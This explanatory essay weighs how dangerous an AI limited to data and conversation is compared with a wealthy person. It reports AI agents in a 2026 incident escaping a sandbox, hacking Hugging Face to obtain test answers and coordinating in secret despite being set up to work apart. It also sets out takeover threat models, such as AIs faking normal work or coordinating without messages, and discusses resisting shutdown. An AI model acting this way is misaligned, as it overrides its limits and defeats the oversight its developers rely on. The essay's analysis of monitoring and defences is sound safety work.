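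How much an AI can do through Alice depends mostly on who she is. If she runs a large drug company, she directs far more money than the well-funded person's $10 million, and a few sentences of advice could change what a laboratory works on. If she is a student with no money, the same advice might lead only to an essay. In either case, the AI can only influence projects that Alice already wants, whereas a well-funded person can start any project they can pay for.

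### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky once tried to show that an AI might persuade a guard to let it out through conversation alone. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was sure they could refuse played the gatekeeper. They would talk privately by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would win by refusing to release the AI. In one game, the volunteer bet $20 and Yudkowsky bet nothing. Yudkowsky won, and he says in a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that he didn't use a trick such as offering the volunteer $21 to give in.

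Eliezer Yudkowsky won his first two AI-box games, in 2002. He then played three more for larger sums, won one, lost two and stopped. Other people have since run their own versions, with mixed results.

Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is surprising when the gatekeeper only has to keep saying no. But with so few games, his real chance of winning could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on someone guarding a real AI. A real guard who gave in might lose a job or worse, while a gatekeeper in the game loses only $20 and may find giving in interesting. A real guard could also walk away from the screen, which the rules of the game did not allow.

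Ricón's argument for AI risk in the Nintil essay doesn't depend on the role-plays, because he assumes an AI no more persuasive than the best human con artist. The large persuasion experiments are better evidence of how AIs can affect people's opinions, because their methods and results are public. However, none tested a guard with orders to refuse.

### Advice to millions of people

An AI that talks to the public doesn't depend on one person, like Alice, who can stop listening. But it usually has to wait for a user to start a conversation, and the user chooses the subject.

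Even so, small influences add up. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks a chatbot in a given week which boiler to buy, and a quarter of them take its advice. With 800 million weekly users, which ChatGPT had in October 2025, the chatbot would determine 20,000 boiler purchases a week. At $2,500 each, that is $50 million a week, or five times the well-funded person's fortune. The AI would receive none of the money and could not spend it on anything else. A rival manufacturer would also have good reason to look for the bias and publicize it.

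The copies of the AI in those conversations don't need to communicate to share a bias. If training has given the model a preference for one make of boiler, every copy has it. A human adviser with a similar bias would reach only a few dozen customers.

With internet access and money, the same AI could choose a boiler, buy it and pay a plumber to fit it, without waiting for anyone to ask.

### Most agents are no longer in a box

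Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea of developers keeping an advanced AI in a box "rather quaint". Fifteen years ago, sceptics told Yudkowsky that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Companies now sell AI that reads customers' email and calendars, and agents that use the web, because people pay for them. A commenter in *AI box question* also doubts that boxing is still a live debate, since so many people want to give current systems full web access.

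Developers still restrict models during training and testing. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that this has a weakness too, because developers train AIs on internet-connected computers, which people have a terrible record of keeping secure. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed that this concern was justified.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

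Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was OpenAI's. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards on several models and was testing how well they could hack in a sandbox without direct internet access. The models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

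OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's main account, gives some idea of why the agents went so far. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the test required more, so they carried on for days without improving their scores.

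The sandbox had failed well before anyone understood the problem. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious it was. OpenAI traced the agents after an alert on 19 July, when Hugging Face had already found and stopped them on its own systems.

The incident is strong evidence that an AI may have a much wider channel than its developers intend to give it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had removed safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they obtained only data and access to computers. Neither company reported that the agents had hired anyone, spent money or damaged equipment.

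### The pause in September

OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes and monitoring its models more closely. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

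On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

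OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of this kind. In October the company said it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

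OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. At 50 tokens a second, roughly the speed of Claude Opus 5, one copy could write 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours but only 1,750 in 35 seconds, or about three pages of text. A large team of agents could still write much more. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, and at that speed they could write 17.5 million tokens before the system stopped them. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or program has noticed the problem.

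### Narrow in training, wide at work

OpenAI set out its new approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline behind several layers of isolation, and teams of its strongest models constantly try to break through those layers. The monitoring system automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

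The channel becomes much wider once OpenAI's staff start using the model for real work. The model can then access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The company still monitors everything the model does, but it relies less on isolation and more on the model behaving as its developers intend.

OpenAI also says it keeps models offline during research because it can't yet count on good behaviour alone to prevent harm at that stage. By the time staff use a model, it has passed further tests of its behaviour. Those tests have to be good enough to catch a model that behaves well only until it gets a wider channel, because such a model could wait for OpenAI to connect it instead of breaking out of a sandbox.

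## Should a data-only AI be treated as being as dangerous as a well-funded person?

A model that behaved well until its developer connected it to the internet, then turned hostile, might do a great deal of harm. But it would pose little threat to civilisation if it could do only what one well-funded person can. None of the people worth at least $10 million in 2024 has overthrown the world's governments, and the property consultancy Knight Frank estimated that there were about 2.3 million of them.

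Nearly all rich people have no wish to cause mass destruction, and even those who do have fallen far short. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had trained scientists and assets that some estimates put at $1 billion. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Osama bin Laden's hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in attacks that cost less than $500,000. One hostile AI with the powers of a rich person could therefore be as dangerous as the worst terrorists, but civilisation would survive it.

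To be more dangerous than a well-funded person, AIs would have to be very numerous, cooperate unusually well or have skills that no human has. Grace thinks that whether they could take over the world probably depends on how much thinking they can do in total. They probably couldn't if all of them together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Only the thinking they devote to their own aims counts, and most of their thinking might go on the jobs people give them.

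### The hostile planet

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes relies on numbers and cooperation. He imagines a hostile planet with about as many skilled humans as there are people on Earth, and a fast-growing population. He thinks people should worry about them even though they have only an internet connection, and about an equally large population of AIs for the same reason. His estimate of several hundred million AI copies is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

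The argument is only about whether AIs would succeed if they wanted to overthrow humanity and worked together. Someone who thinks AIs will have harmless goals can accept all of it and still not be worried.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in one way, because the people of another planet would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth could switch them off. But it leaves out the advantage AIs would have from starting inside human companies, with passwords and customers. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to use this position to get a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers without interference. Human allies might own it on paper, or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work.

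Karnofsky expects such AIs to behave well until enough of them can act together. He compares this to a revolution, in which people suddenly start fighting once they see a real chance of winning. He thinks there would probably be warning signs, but people might not have time to act on them.

This is a good reply to those who expect AI to become dangerous slowly and visibly. It applies less to the systems of late 2026. OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents was about one thirty-thousandth the size of Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and it ran on OpenAI's own computers.

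### Speed, memory and planning

In his Nintil essay, Ricón's argument relies on the AI's speed, memory and planning, without superhuman manipulation. He compares his imaginary AI to a team the size of Google, so it is far more capable than one rich person.

One of Ricón's scenarios continues the story of the company whose founder nobody meets. The AI does most of the work itself and invents colleagues on the internal messaging system, so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company designs robots, and eventually a factory runs without human workers. Ricón acknowledges that somebody would probably notice, and that it isn't clear that anyone can design good robots without trial and error and experts on site. He concludes that, without advanced nanotechnology, an AI needs either people's cooperation or many general-purpose robots.

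Some writers on AI risk think finding flaws in particular plans is pointless. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict the champion's moves. Similarly, people might know that a superintelligence would succeed without knowing how. Yudkowsky named this idea Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Ricón rejects the strong version of the idea because people already know roughly how physics works and can guess an AI's first moves, such as hacking and bribery. The chess comparison also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A champion who starts with only a king and two pawns can lose to a beginner, and a data-only AI starts without hands or property. If Ricón is right, defenders can make an AI's first moves harder even if they can't predict its whole plan.

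### Keeping hold of the power stations

In Understanding AI, Lee's doubts lead him to recommend that people keep control of physical assets such as power stations, factories and weapons, and be cautious about introducing robots and driverless cars that a hostile AI could take over. He expects the world to contain billions of intelligent AIs, some with harmful goals, just as every society has some criminals. He thinks it is easier to limit the damage they can do than to prevent every one of them from existing. He adds that terrorists and foreign governments make most of these precautions worthwhile anyway.

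His approach doesn't require anyone to know what an AI wants, but it protects physical assets much better than it protects money or secrets. The thieves who took more than $6 billion from Binance never had to touch a machine. His approach also depends on companies not giving AI control of more equipment, even though doing so can often save them money.

Grace raises a different doubt by applying the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations:

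1. Corporations pursue goals.
2. Their goals don't match those of humanity as a whole.
3. They can do far more than any individual.
4. So they should be expected to take control of the future.

Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity, so anyone who thinks AI will do so has to explain the difference. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. An AI with 10,000 copies doesn't need 10,000 willing employees, though it would still need people for its physical work, and they could refuse too.

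A hostile AI would also face people who have their own AI. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expected models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Karnofsky thinks this kind of balance of power fails if the AIs on both sides prefer each other to humans. That is possible, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did find a way to cooperate when OpenAI had meant them to work separately. But those agents were all trying to pass the same test, whereas a defending model would have to abandon its task to help an attacker. A company can make this less likely by defending itself with a model from a different developer, although developers train on similar data and might produce models with similar faults.

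### Prison and the off switch

Most rich people have a lot to lose. Suppose a crime would bring someone a gain G if it succeeded, the chance of getting caught is q, and getting caught would cost them L. A purely selfish person stays honest as long as

q × L > (1 − q) × G.

Someone with $10 million, a family and 40 years left to live has a lot to lose, so L is very large and even a modest risk of prison is usually enough to deter them.

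L might be close to zero for an AI that doesn't care about being switched off, or that cares only that some copy carries on with the plan. An AI that wants only to finish its current task has no stake in what happens to it afterwards. But Grace notes that AIs with short-term goals have little reason to attempt anything as long and expensive as taking over the world.

An AI that minds being switched off is easier to threaten but has more reason to resist. Google added the risk of models resisting shutdown to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

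Developers can make up for weak deterrence by acting quickly. They don't need to find a suspect or hold a trial before they stop an AI, and they can stop every copy on their own servers at once, which no police force can do to a criminal gang. But this works only while the developers control all the copies, so it won't be enough if someone steals the model's parameters or the developers publish them.

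*How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes three last resorts that the research organisation RAND has examined. Governments could release another AI to hunt the rogue one, shut down parts of the internet, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to destroy electronics. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, concluded that existing technical tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had spread around the world. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and still miss some copies, and a hunting AI might itself get out of control. Copies would be easier to find if the model were so large that each one needed a large data centre.

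### An illustration: counting attacks

A rough way to compare AIs with people is to multiply

number of actors × chance that each one intends an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose there are 1,000 well-funded people, each with a 0.001 chance per year of attempting a serious attack, and one attempt in ten succeeds. They would carry out 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Now suppose there are 100,000 AIs that are just as competent but ten times less likely to attempt an attack. They would carry out 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 successful attack a year. As a group, the AIs would be ten times as dangerous as the people, even though each AI is much safer than a person.

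These numbers are invented, and the one for people is surely too high. If it applied to all 2.3 million people with $10 million, multimillionaires would carry out 230 successful attacks every year. The useful result is that, to cause no more attacks than the 1,000 people, each AI could have at most a 0.00001 chance of attempting one, a hundredth of the figure for people.

The calculation assumes that each AI decides independently, which is reasonable for 100,000 strangers but not for 100,000 copies of one model. If training has given one copy a hostile goal, the others probably have it too. In the extreme case, there is a 0.0001 chance each year that all the copies attack and a 0.9999 chance that none do. The average is still one successful attack a year, but thousands of years pass without an attack and then 10,000 succeed at once.

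| Assumption | Average successful attacks a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who decide separately | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 AIs that decide separately | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 copies that all attack together or not at all | 1 | 0.01% |
| The same copies, but the first attempt leads to a shutdown of all of them | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Ten thousand attacks on one day would be far worse than the same number spread over ten thousand years, because hospitals and repair crews could not handle them all at once. A long quiet period would also be very weak evidence that the copies were safe.

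The last row shows that having identical copies can help defenders too. If one copy acts too early and the developer notices, the developer can withdraw the whole model, whereas police who catch one criminal learn little about a thousand others. The danger is much greater if the copies can agree on a time to act. They might do this without exchanging messages, by all reacting to the same public event.

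Real copies fall between these extremes. They share a model but receive different instructions and read different things, so a user might turn one copy hostile without affecting the rest.

### What the laboratories measure

The main AI companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by setting thresholds for its capabilities, not by comparing it to a well-funded person. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High without first reducing its risks sufficiently. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

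In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Astra, its next model, reaching this threshold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to do so. Despite this, OpenAI released Astra to the public that month, with stronger safeguards.

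OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, comes closer to comparing AI with a person. It covers the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Bin Laden passed that threshold, while Aum's subway attack killed fewer than 50 people, so OpenAI is already planning for harm on the scale that a well-funded person could cause. The framework also covers anything an AI does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

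For loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers:

| Tier | Skill at complex projects | Ability to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable, but below an expert human | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Broadly equal to an expert human | Reliably evades many kinds of test and monitoring |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

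The tiers don't account for how much money a model can use or how many copies of it are running. One Tier 2 model that can only answer questions gets the same rating as 10,000 copies of it with access to a company's bank account. However, OpenAI considers how it will release a model when it chooses safeguards, and it calls most of these tiers exploratory.

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promises specific protections at the weapons threshold whatever its competitors do, but at the sabotage threshold it promises only to describe what its models can do and how it monitors them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also provides for risk reports and outside reviews of those reports.

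*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "harmful manipulation", meaning that somebody could misuse a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high. The framework treats manipulation as a danger from people who use AI. An AI that manipulates people for its own ends would be a misalignment problem, which the framework handles separately.

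OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would address the danger from superhuman skill, but not the danger from Karnofsky's planet, whose inhabitants are no cleverer than humans.

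### An employee with too many keys

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should instead treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, The Next Web reported. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

An insider is a better guide than a well-funded person to the danger of an AI that works inside a company, because an insider's power depends on access and has little to do with personal wealth. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million of Barings Bank's money and bankrupted it in 1995. He could hide his losses because the bank let him both make trades and settle them. Banks normally give those jobs to two different people, and a company can divide an AI's permissions the same way. But two copies of one model may share the same fault, so the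 second job should go to a person or a different model.

The well-funded person is the better model for an AI that has escaped from its developer or works for a criminal. No employer controls such an AI's access, and it can approach any company as a stranger.

### Making society harder to attack

Some researchers want society to prepare for hostile AIs in case nobody prevents them. Ricón, in Nintil, recommends better cybersecurity, better defences against disease, and cooperation between the owners of large data centres. He thinks this may be more practical than making sure that AI systems never do harm. He also has a political reason, which is that if a hostile AI could easily take over the world, an obedient one could do so for its owner.

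Ivan Vendrov, who commented on a draft, objected that this was like dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers, when engineering a safer car is far cheaper than rebuilding every road. Ricón agreed about the cost but replied that some people will build or use dangerous AI on purpose. The rise in AI-run cyberattacks since September supports his reply, because people deliberately used AI to carry out those attacks. Society probably needs both safer AI and stronger defenses against dangerous AI.

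RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater have suggested starting with defences that intelligence can't overcome. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, they add defences, ending with a one-time pad. Alice shifts each letter by a random amount that only she and Bob know, and never uses the same list of shifts again. An intercepted six-letter message could then equally well mean "ATTACK" or "RETIRE", and AIvan couldn't work out which, however intelligent it was. Most everyday encryption lacks this guarantee because it relies on problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, and a clever enough AI might find one.

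AIvan could still trick Alice into revealing the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest requiring several people to approve anything important. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and three guards must all agree to open a door. If their decisions are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. If half of the guards who refuse also report the attempt, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. But their decisions may not be independent. A forged order from their boss might fool all three, so each should check it in a different way.

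Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to slow an attacker down and increase the chance that somebody notices, but they don't promise perfect protection. They present even this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Their approach would also take a long time to apply everywhere, because a waterworks with 20-year-old controllers may need a decade, even if a bank can require a second signature within a week.
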